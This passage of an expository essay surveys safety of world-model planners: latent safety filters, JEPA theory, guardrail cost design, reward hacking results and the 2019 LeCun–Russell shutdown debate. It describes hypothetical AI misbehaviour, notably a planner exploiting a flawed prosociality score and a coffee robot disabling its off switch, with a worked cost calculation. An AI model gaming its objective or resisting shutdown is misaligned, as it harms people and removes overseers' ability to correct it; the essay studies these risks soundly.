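The grid used in standard reachability analysis is impractical for camera images. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the grid with neural networks. They train a world model on recordings of a robot and a classifier $\ell$ on labelled images to tell safe latent states from failures. They then use reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate the reachability value $V$, with $\ell$ as the safety margin. As before, a negative $V$ means the robot will fail whatever it does. This reinforcement learning also produces a backup policy that keeps $V$ as high as possible. During operation, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. It passes the action if $V$ is above a small threshold and otherwise lets the backup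 policy act.

The researchers first tested this on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle. The car's real state has only three numbers, so they could compute the exact answer for comparison. They tested 250 starting states from which a perfect controller stays safe. The filter working from images kept the car safe in 240 of them, and a learned filter that received the car's true position and heading did so in 246. With good data, working from images therefore reduced safety only slightly.

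The second test had a safety rule that was harder to express as a formula. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and could touch or tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Its controller, trained with the DreamerV3 method, already had a penalty for toppling a block. Nakamura and colleagues added either their own filter or SQRL, an earlier method that overrides actions whose estimated risk of a violation exceeds a chosen threshold. They ran each version 50 times.

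| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one example, the filter detected halfway through a 28-step run that the blocks were bound to fall, while the classifier did so only at the end. Even so, the arm toppled a block in one run out of five.

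A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of deliberate spills. The researchers then gave the arm a controller that lifted the bag by its closed end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. With only 15 filtered runs, the result is compatible with a true spill rate between about 8% and 55%.

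The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Those bags are stiffer and the sweets inside have different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the predictor had not learned how they move.

They acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and $V$ can each be wrong. Premise 5 fails if the classifier misjudges a correctly predicted state, and premise 4 probably fails for the M&M's bags. The filter can also prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict, so the recordings have to include some failures, which are easy to collect when they involve sweets but not when they involve injuries.

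### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

Missing data can also make a filter too conservative. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without any right turns, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn would avoid the obstacle. The jumping car shows the opposite result, and designers cannot tell in advance which will occur.

Seo and colleagues therefore extended the filter to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state and measure how much its members' predictions disagree, leaving out the randomness that all of them predict. A transition with too much disagreement counts as a failure when the filter learns $V$, so the backup policy steers away from it in advance. The measure depends on the current state and action because the predicted state alone can look familiar even when the transition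 is impossible, as it did after the car's jump.

Designers can set the limit on disagreement by *conformal prediction*, which takes a threshold from a ranked list of past scores. Suppose they record one uncertainty score for each of 99 test runs. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th lowest of the 99. The method doesn't assume a particular distribution of scores, but it does require the new run to be interchangeable with the old ones.

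The calibration runs contain only familiar situations, so the guarantee limits how often the filter flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a new hazard. Seo and colleagues report that the filter prevented failures in three camera-based tasks, in simulation and on a real robot arm. In one task, it corrected a person playing the block-stacking game Jenga by remote control.

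### Learning from observed prediction errors

Disagreement is a useful warning only if the models disagree when they are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a simulated car's world model on 1,500 recordings and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low everywhere because all its members had learned the same speed from the same recordings. The car crashed with both filters described above and with a third that adapts its safety threshold.

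Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error directly. At each step it compares the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the model predicted with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert.$$

Recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter scores an action by the lowest $V$ it can find within that radius, which is a form of worst-case planning. As the errors grew in the slippery zone, so did the radius, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also report fewer failures than with earlier filters in tests with a simulated arm and on real hardware.

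The radius adapts through a target $\alpha$ for how often the error may exceed it. The filter uses a working value $\alpha_t$ and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 if not, and $\eta$ is a step size. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next radius larger. There is also an upper limit on the radius, calibrated on earlier runs, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible.

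Their theorem limits the share of steps in which the error exceeds the radius. With high probability, over $T$ steps it is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \eta}{T\eta},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is a tolerance from the calibration of the upper limit. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\eta$ are both 0.05 and the run has 200 steps, the share can be as high as 24.5%. A car needs only one badly timed miss to crash. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and a slippery floor that none of them contained breaks this assumption, even though the filter coped with it in the experiment.

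The planner also observes an error only after it has acted on the wrong prediction. In the coffee example, the robot learns that the floor is slippery only when it slips. The correction works when the first error is small and the danger is still some distance away, as it was for the car, but it cannot help if the first wrong prediction is the harmful one. It also cannot help if the hazard is not visible to the camera, because then the inferred state is wrong too.

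### When a JEPA recovers the real state

These filters are meant to limit the damage from an inaccurate world model. Two papers that LeCun co-authored in May 2026 concern the model itself. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that under certain conditions a JEPA's latent state contains the true state of the world, up to a rotation.

LeJEPA is a training method that prevents collapse by making the latent states follow a standard bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution. Let the true state $z$ be a list of numbers such as positions and angles. A camera turns it into an image in some unknown way, and the encoder turns the image into a latent state $h(z)$. Training looks at pairs of related states, $z$ and $z'$, such as those in two nearby video frames, and minimises

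$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

Suppose the true numbers are also independent and Gaussian, and that at each time step, each number shrinks by a factor $\rho$ and has random noise added. Then the best encoder is $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

The proof compares straight and distorted encoders. Because the spread of $h(z)$ is fixed, minimising the distance is the same as maximising the correlation between $h(z)$ and $h(z')$. Each output of the encoder can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of the variance that add up to 1. The correlation is then

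$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots$$

Since $\rho$ is below 1, this correlation is highest when the whole output is linear. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one has 0.81. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds whose true numbers change independently, with steady statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee.

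### When latent planning matches real planning

By a further theorem, planning in the latent space gives the same plan and cost as planning with the true state if $h(z) = Qz$, rotating the state does not change the costs, and the model has the correct transitions. Distance to a goal meets the cost condition as long as the same encoder processes the goal image, because rotating two points together does not change the distance between them.

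A guardrail on a single quantity can fail if the encoder rotates the true state. Suppose the state $z$ consists of the distance to a person and the robot's speed, and the encoder rotates it by 45 degrees. The first latent number then mixes distance and speed, so a limit on it would not enforce a minimum distance from the person. If $Q$ is the rotation and $h(z) = Qz$ is the encoder's output, a quantity $w \cdot z$ equals $(Qw)\cdot h(z)$, so designers only need to estimate the weights $Qw$ from labelled examples. This is much easier than finding a distance in an arbitrarily distorted latent space, but the estimate is also learned and can be wrong.

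Later work tries to remove the rotation. *DSReg* (2026) argues that no requirement on the distribution of the latent states can remove it, and proposes a different way to recover the individual variables. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that a JEPA can recover them under certain assumptions if its training also uses the agent's actions.

The condition on transitions is the larger gap for premise 4. Klindt and colleagues write that the model must still learn how actions change the state, and their theorems don't bound the error in those learned transitions. Even an encoder that perfectly recovers the position of a bag of sweets would not show how a stiffer bag will move.

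They tested the need for Gaussian data on a simulated robot arm with two joints, using an encoder that received only images of the arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the latent state recovered the angles with an $R^2$ of up to 0.95, where 1 means perfect linear recovery. When they instead used 10,000 recordings of a trained controller moving the arm towards goals, the true angles explained at most half of the variation in the latent state. With pairs of consecutive frames, the latent state recovered one joint's angle with an $R^2$ of 0.71 and the other's not at all, so a linear guardrail could not have measured the second joint's angle. With pairs eight frames apart, the $R^2$ was about 0.8 for each joint.

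The goal-directed recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions, so the test does not show which one mattered most. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk through all the states. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) similarly concludes that latent distances have physical meaning only if the data cover the states broadly enough. This advice is difficult to apply to guardrails, because a random walk through all the states of a kitchen includes those in which the robot hits someone. Developers can collect such data in a simulator, but the simulator has to be accurate.

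### How current models respond to small changes

The other paper, by Maes and colleagues, presents a benchmark that lets researchers change one feature of a simulated task at a time. When the starting positions and goals for Push-T came from expert runs like those in training, LeWM succeeded in 94% of trials and PLDM, another JEPA, in 78%. DINO-WM, the type of model Nakamura and colleagues used for the Skittles, succeeded in 92%. When they came from random movements instead, success fell to about 51% for both JEPAs and 20% for DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues then changed the scene's appearance as well.

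| Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing a colour does not alter how the block moves, so LeWM's fall from 51% to 6% shows that its predictions or its goal distance depended on irrelevant features. LeWM did better on green backgrounds than on most others, possibly because the target marker in the training images was green.

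Maes and colleagues also compared prediction errors in successful and failed trials, using 256 trials at each of four levels of unfamiliarity. The errors grew as conditions became less familiar, but at each level they were about the same whether the plan succeeded or failed. Developers therefore cannot certify a plan by showing that the model's overall prediction error is small. The same problem may affect filters like Cao and Bansal's, which use the size of the latent error as their signal, though failing to place a block does not necessarily cause harm.

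Tech Times, which reported on both papers, suggested that narrow training data could explain the brittleness. It may explain some of the drop between expert and random positions. It explains the effect of colour less fully, because even recordings covering every position of the block would not have taught the encoder about a new background.

The models would probably perform somewhat better in a well-designed robot than in this benchmark. Each planner carried out 25 steps before taking a new observation and had only 50 steps in total, so it could correct its plan only once. More frequent replanning would help with errors in the predicted movements, but less with an encoder that encodes every image incorrectly. The trials also had no guardrails, so they measure how often a planner misses its goal, not how often it does something unsafe. The software includes a planner that accepts explicit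 constraints such as safety margins. Researchers could use it to count how often a plan that the model predicts to be safe breaks a guardrail in the simulator.

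## Whether the guardrail cost measures the intended harm

A planner can search well, stay inside a safe set and predict every outcome correctly, and still hurt someone if its guardrail cost is low for that harm. Premise 5 rules this out by requiring a high cost wherever there is real harm. How hard this is depends mostly on the kind of harm the designers want to prevent.

### What designers can write by hand

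| Kind of term | Examples | How to compute it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | Force, temperature, distance | A formula over sensor readings | The quantity may not track the harm |
| Recognisable event | A blade near a person, a spill | A classifier trained on labelled examples | Unfamiliar scenes |
| Human concept | Deception, suffering, consent | At best, a classifier trained on people's judgements | The judgements may not capture the concept |

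Designers can write a limit on force or temperature in one line of code. But a sensor measures only the present, so a planner also has to predict future readings, which in a latent world model requires another learned function. The limit may also fail to prevent the intended harm, since a gripper force that is safe for an adult's hand could injure a baby's.

Designers can't write a formula over pixels for "a blade near a person", so they have to train a classifier. Nakamura and colleagues trained one for their latent safety filter and required a minimum margin between its scores for safe states and for failures, because otherwise it could have met its training objective by returning zero for every state. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter whose operator can set a new constraint after training by supplying an image of what to avoid. The filter then treats latent states similar to that image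 as failures. This saves labelling, but it relies on latent similarity, which can be a poor measure of what matters.

Human concepts such as assault and deception are harder because the evidence is often missing from the scene. An image of one person cutting another could show surgery or an assault, and the difference may be a consent form the patient signed the day before. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes. A classifier can use such facts only if the latent state contains them and the people who labelled the examples knew them.

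Designers could compensate for a poor classifier with caution, since premise 5 allows a guardrail to penalise harmless states too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines the drawbacks of this approach. If an encoder does not record whether a knife is in its sheath, a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous movements with bare knives will also block 99% of the same movements with sheathed ones, because both have the same encoding. Caution about distance does little to limit a robot, which can stay half a metre from everyone and still deliver coffee, but an assistant that avoided every statement that might mislead someone could say very little.

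### Byrnes's argument against prosocial terms

The two guardrails LeCun put first in 2025, submission to humans and empathy, are human concepts. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to write cost functions for such concepts, had already argued that LeCun's 2022 paper gives no method for building these functions. The paper has only short descriptions, such as a low cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans and a high cost when it perceives their pain. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he works out what developers might do if they followed these descriptions.

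The "Prosociality Score Model" is a network trained on video from a robot. Paid raters score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether nearby people are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether someone is in pain. The network learns to predict the average of these ratings, with pain counted negatively, and is then frozen and put in the intrinsic cost.

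The score can be wrong even if the network reproduces every rating. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they deliriously thank it for continuing. This scene could get the highest scores for joy, praise and human company, and the lowest for pain.

The network must also rate scenes unlike those in its training data. In Byrnes's example, an AI finds films of happy people rewarding because the network mistakenly gives them a high score. The AI then starts making its own films and discovers that certain textures raise the score further.

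The critic has to generalise in the same way, because an agent that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything it has experienced.

The planner searches for the lowest cost, so it will tend to find inputs that the score model or the critic wrongly rates as good, just as it finds errors in the world model. Byrnes concludes that the agent would have strange motives that nobody could predict. He expects these motives to be hard to fix even with a reproducible test case, because making networks robust to deliberately chosen, unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem.

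The argument applies best to agents with many options. A robot arm that can only move cups will not find the heroin plan, and people can test much of what it might do. Byrnes also acknowledges that he is guessing at the implementation. But LeCun has not published a more detailed implementation for empathy, and he told Thompson in 2025 that designing guardrails was not a solved problem.

### Replies to Byrnes

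One commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module reads the world model's latent state, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the score model generalise but could make labelling harder. If someone feels physically good but is psychologically distressed, the right label may depend on which of these the latent state represents, and labellers cannot easily tell.

Another suggested training a network on video and text until it could predict how a typical person would feel. Byrnes answered that a network trained to predict the next frame only predicts the next frame. To make it rate feelings, developers would have to train it further on labelled examples, which is the procedure he had criticised.

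A third proposal was to measure how people today would judge an outcome if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. This would rule out the heroin plan. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's suggestions are easy to improve, but said that nobody has a cost function that gives strong reason to believe the agent would be safe. He takes human kindness as evidence that such a function probably exists. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of code, or a few thousand at most, though nobody knows what those lines are.

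*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) proposes additions to the architecture, including an "Altruism Controller" that would learn how much prosocial and self-interested terms, such as energy use, normally contribute to a plan's cost. Energy use may reasonably determine how a robot moves its arm, but the robot's plan for the day should depend mainly on whether people will be happy. If self-interested terms influenced a plan unusually strongly, the controller would make the agent reconsider it. Leventov admits that this is no "ironclad guarantee", because the controller could fail or the agent could tamper with it. The controller would also miss Byrnes's central case, since a plan that exploits a faulty prosocial score looks unusually altruistic.

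Leventov also suggested adding parts to the critic to judge whether a plan meets standards from ethics, physics, psychology and other disciplines. He noted that people disagree about these standards, and doubted that a network could learn them from examples. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov then proposed training the planner on plans written by a language model, but this works only if the language model's plans are already safe.

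### A frozen cost on a changing latent state

In the same discussion, Byrnes asked how the intrinsic cost could stay fixed while the latent variables it depends on keep changing. Suppose the latent state is two numbers, the robot's distance from a person in metres and its speed in metres per second, and the guardrail cost is high when the first number is below 0.5. A robot 0.3 metres from a person and moving at 1.2 metres per second has the latent state $(0.3,\ 1.2)$, so its guardrail cost is high.

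The world model then trains on new recordings, which rotate its encoder's output by 90 degrees, so the latent state for the same situation is now $(1.2,\ -0.3)$. The frozen guardrail still uses the first number, which is now 1.2, and returns zero. The robot can perform its tasks as well as before, because rotation does not change the distance between a predicted state and the goal, so its developers may not notice the fault. A real update would usually cause a smaller shift, but that would also move the guardrail's boundary and be harder to spot.

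Freezing the world model as well would prevent this, but then the agent could never learn that a new floor is slippery. Designers could instead keep a fixed set of labelled images, encode them again after every update to the world model, and retrain the guardrail on the new encodings. The human labels would then be the immutable part. The retrained guardrail would be only as good as the labelled images, and designers would have to test it before the agent acted again.

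*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three designs that suggest other remedies:

- Designers can train a classifier on top of a frozen world model. This keeps the latent state still, but the state may lack the information the classifier needs.
- They can include the safety labels in the world model's own training, which encourages the latent state to retain that information. The classifier then changes along with the model.
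- They can train a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. Updates to the world model do not affect this encoder, but a planner scores predicted states, so the guardrail would also need a predictor that works with it.

Leventov answered that "immutable" can mean learning very slowly. He thought the cost and the upper levels of the world model should change only between versions of the AI, and perhaps very little over any five-year period, so that people can keep up. This would give up much of the benefit of an agent that learns from its mistakes.

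The post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* is more optimistic about interpreting the latent state. If researchers learn to decode it, they can check each plan for catastrophic states before the agent acts. One commenter objected that the world model might be a "shifting inscrutable mess" in which it is hard to reliably identify anything, including people.

### What happens to goods the objective leaves out

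Even a well-measured cost covers only what its designers thought to include. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with $L$ attributes that people value. A robot's objective includes only $J$ of them, and a shared resource limits how much of all $L$ the world can contain.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, so the true utility is the sum of the four. The limit is that their squares add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. With starting values chosen for illustration and no attribute allowed below zero, the system passes through these states:

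| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| End, with a guardrail keeping diversity at 5 or more | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5 | 0 | 12.2 | 17.2 |

At first, optimising the incomplete objective makes people better off. Past the midpoint, the objective keeps rising but true utility falls, ending below where it started. A guardrail on diversity preserves diversity, but the system still gives up all the well-being.

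Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They prove this by noting that otherwise the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute a little further and use the freed resource to raise a mentioned one.

Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. Let $U(s)$ be the true utility of state $s$, and let $C(s) \le 0$ be the resource limit. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute. Suppose that for every level $u$ the set

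$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is closed and bounded, meaning that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Then complete optimisation of any continuous objective that increases with the attributes it mentions pushes utility to $u$ or below, provided some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the condition holds.

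The theorem assumes that the robot always gains from more of what it is told to pursue. This assumption fits open-ended tasks, such as running a factory as cheaply as possible, better than finite ones, such as "put the cup on the table". Once the cup is on the table, the planner gains nothing by continuing. This is an advantage of finite tasks, although a robot carrying the cup may still break a vase that the guardrail cost doesn't list.

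### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Leaving something out does not always cause trouble. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals of the two rewards under policy $\pi$. The rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies with

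$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

so that switching policies improves one reward and worsens the other.

In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards cleaning just the attic and the bedroom, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning just the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true reward.

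The safe case no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom every time scores 2 on the two-room proxy and is truly worth 2. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen every time, and the attic nine times in ten, scores only 1.9 but is worth 2.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions where the agent can use any random policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be indifferent between them. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. If two linear functions both vary and rank policies differently, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

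They prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in these frequencies, but finding it requires knowing the true reward. They also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since an agent may never encounter the policies that cause the problem. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking less strictly, as optimising the proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than that of a base policy, such as typical human driving.

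These theorems do not refute premise 5, which requires only that the guardrail never give real harm a low cost, not that it rank all plans correctly. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward. But the constraint still has to cover the harm, and the task cost is still a proxy for everything the constraint leaves out.

Their advice fits LeCun's design poorly. They recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before deployment. A planner optimises its cost again at every decision, so testers cannot validate every plan in advance.

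### Learning guardrails from demonstrations

Designers who cannot write a guardrail might infer it from the behaviour of people who already respect it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for doing this. If experts never take a rewarding shortcut, something probably forbids it. One method trains a network $\phi(\tau)$ to estimate the probability that a trajectory $\tau$ is acceptable, adjusting the network to make the experts' recorded behaviour as likely as possible.

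The method assumes that the reward is known, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicit. If a courier avoids a steep street because she dislikes hills and the reward omits that dislike, the method may infer that the street is forbidden. It also learns little about harms the experts had no incentive to cause. Human drivers gain nothing by blocking an ambulance's radio, so recordings of them do not show that blocking it is forbidden.

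Another problem arises even with good demonstrations. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover the states from which failure has become unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. The car, for example, needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a careful driver is never 30 metres from an obstacle at that speed. The method therefore marks this state as forbidden, although the car has not yet hit anything.

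For the same car this is useful, because the states that remain are roughly the safe set a terminal constraint needs. But the learned boundary depends on how quickly the car can stop. On a wet road where the car needs 50 metres to stop, the constraint would still allow it to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 45 metres from the obstacle, and it would hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. A guardrail that recorded only "do not hit the obstacle" would transfer to the wet road, given a correct world model and a long enough horizon.

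### Penalising side effects

An *impact penalty* is meant to protect goods that nobody listed by discouraging change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that Armstrong and Levinstein suggested in 2017 penalising the difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been without the AI. They also prove that if a robot keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, and its objective values the mentioned ones correctly, each gain in the objective is a real gain.

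The robot has to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to avoid listing them by restricting changes to the overall state of the world, but that also penalises harmless changes and changes that people asked for. In a latent world model, a cost based on distance from the starting state would probably penalise a moved shadow as well as a broken vase.

Even a perfect impact penalty can stop a system from doing anything useful. If the recommendation system has to keep diversity and well-being at 7 each, their squares use up 98 of the available 100, so revenue and engagement cannot rise above their starting total of 2. Reaching the best state, with every attribute at 5, requires giving up some diversity and well-being.

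### When repair after a failure works

LeCun proposes improving imperfect guardrails by trial and error. Byrnes quotes LeCun's 2022 paper as saying that the intrinsic cost must not be subject to learning, "nor to external modifications". This seems to rule out such improvements, but LeCun presumably means only changes made while the agent is running.

Repair can work well in simulation. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started with hand-written rewards that led agents to behave badly. One of their examples is a reward for average traffic speed, which can lead self-driving cars to block motorway on-ramps. Their method keeps the original reward $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ and learns a correction $g$:

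$$\hat r_{\text{new}} = \hat r_{\text{proxy}} + g.$$

In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward, pairs the agent's runs with runs of a safe but mediocre reference policy, and collects judgements about which run in each pair is better. If the original reward already ranks a pair the way the judgement does, training favours leaving that reward unchanged. Otherwise, it favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one, much as a designer adds a penalty after an incident.

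On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. This supports LeCun's view that a few targeted corrections can fix a bad objective. However, the judgements came from a formula based on the true reward, so they contained none of the misunderstandings that human judges might have. The agent also had to carry out the bad behaviour in each round before the method could correct it.

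Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which repair is guaranteed to help. The person must choose the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. At the start of the example these are revenue and engagement, so the designers' choice is right until all four attributes reach 5. The robot must also be efficient, lowering unmentioned attributes only when this serves the objective. Without this condition, the robot could destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and switching it off immediately would give the best worst-case outcome. Finally, the robot must change the world slowly enough for the person to intervene before its actions become harmful. A system that went from the start to the end of the table between two inspections would have done more harm than good by the second inspection.

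Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining repair with impact limits can reach the best state. In the first round, the person lets the system trade well-being against revenue while it holds everything else fixed, which brings both to 5 and raises utility from 16 to 18. Trading diversity against engagement then raises utility to 20. But the person has to include well-being in the objective for the first round, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe well-being as extremely hard to measure.

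Repair also removes common faults much faster than rare ones. If one fault causes a failure in 1% of runs, a thousand test runs will almost certainly reveal it. If the same 1% comes from a hundred separate faults, each causing a failure in one run in 10,000, a thousand runs will reveal only about ten of them. Fixing those lowers the failure rate only to about 0.9%. The planner may then start exploiting a fault that had rarely mattered.

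Success so far may not show how close the next failure is. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate this turning point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how strongly developers optimise it. In the recommendation example, the turning point is easy to find only because the true utility is known. The paper also claims that collapse is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, but this is less secure because it relies largely on the lack of a proof that the errors are harmless. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

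Trial and error is therefore a reasonable way to improve a guardrail against spilled coffee or a bumped elbow, where failures are visible, minor and similar in the laboratory and the home. It is a poor way to find out that a guardrail against deception does not work, because testers cannot correct a deception they do not notice. It is also unacceptable when the first failure could kill many people. Even minor failures can be repaired only if the agent lets people change its objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume in their proofs.

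## Whether a cost-minimising planner can be stopped and corrected

Premise 6 is that people can stop the agent and change its cost. A planner may have a reason to prevent this, because being switched off usually leaves its task unfinished, which has a high cost. LeCun and Stuart Russell argued about the problem in 2019, and researchers have since tried to write an objective under which an agent accepts being stopped.

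### The 2019 debate

The argument began when LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in a *Scientific American* opinion piece that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In the online discussion reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell replied that the danger does not depend on such a drive. He described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. This is a case of instrumental convergence, because staying switched on helps with almost any task.

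LeCun gave five answers:

- The robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without "safeguard terms".
- They would have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms later.
- Even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable.
- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win.

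He compared the safeguard terms to brakes. Cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody builds them.

LeCun later called his safeguard terms guardrails. If one is missing, he proposes adding it afterwards, but Russell's robot might not let people do that, because anyone who can change its objective can also stop it from fetching coffee.

Zador doubted that attacking people would be the robot's best plan, because they might retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that attacking was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that researchers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. Even if Zador is right that the robot is less likely to attack people, it is no easier to stop.

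LeCun also pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell thought this showed that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports both of them, because people did correct the objective, but only after it had done harm. Nothing suggests that the software could predict or resist the correction.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated much of the discussion, thought the disagreement was about whether people can deal with misaligned objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell, given the stakes, was not. Bengio added that mistakes by more powerful agents do more damage and leave less time for correction. LeCun agreed that objectives must be updatable, because nobody can predict all their consequences, but disagreed about the risk of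 accidentally building a dangerous system whose objective people could not modify.

He also objected that AI systems in 2019 were trained in advance and then acted without evaluating their objective. The planner he proposed three years later evaluates its objective at every decision, so this objection can't be used to defend it.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose failing to deliver the coffee costs the robot 1, delivering it costs nothing, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected cost is 0.1. If it can disable the switch for less than 0.1, for example by spending a little extra time, the lowest-cost plan is to disable it.

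More generally, let $V$ be the cost of failing at the task, $p$ the chance of shutdown, $c$ the cost of the effort needed to disable the switch, and $G$ a guardrail cost for disabling it. The robot disables the switch if

$$pV > c + G.$$

A guardrail cost of 0.2 prevents this, even if disabling the switch takes no effort. But a fixed penalty weight has a familiar weakness, which is that a large enough task value can outweigh it. If someone assigns a task with $V = 100$, the expected loss from shutdown rises to 10 and the robot disables the switch.

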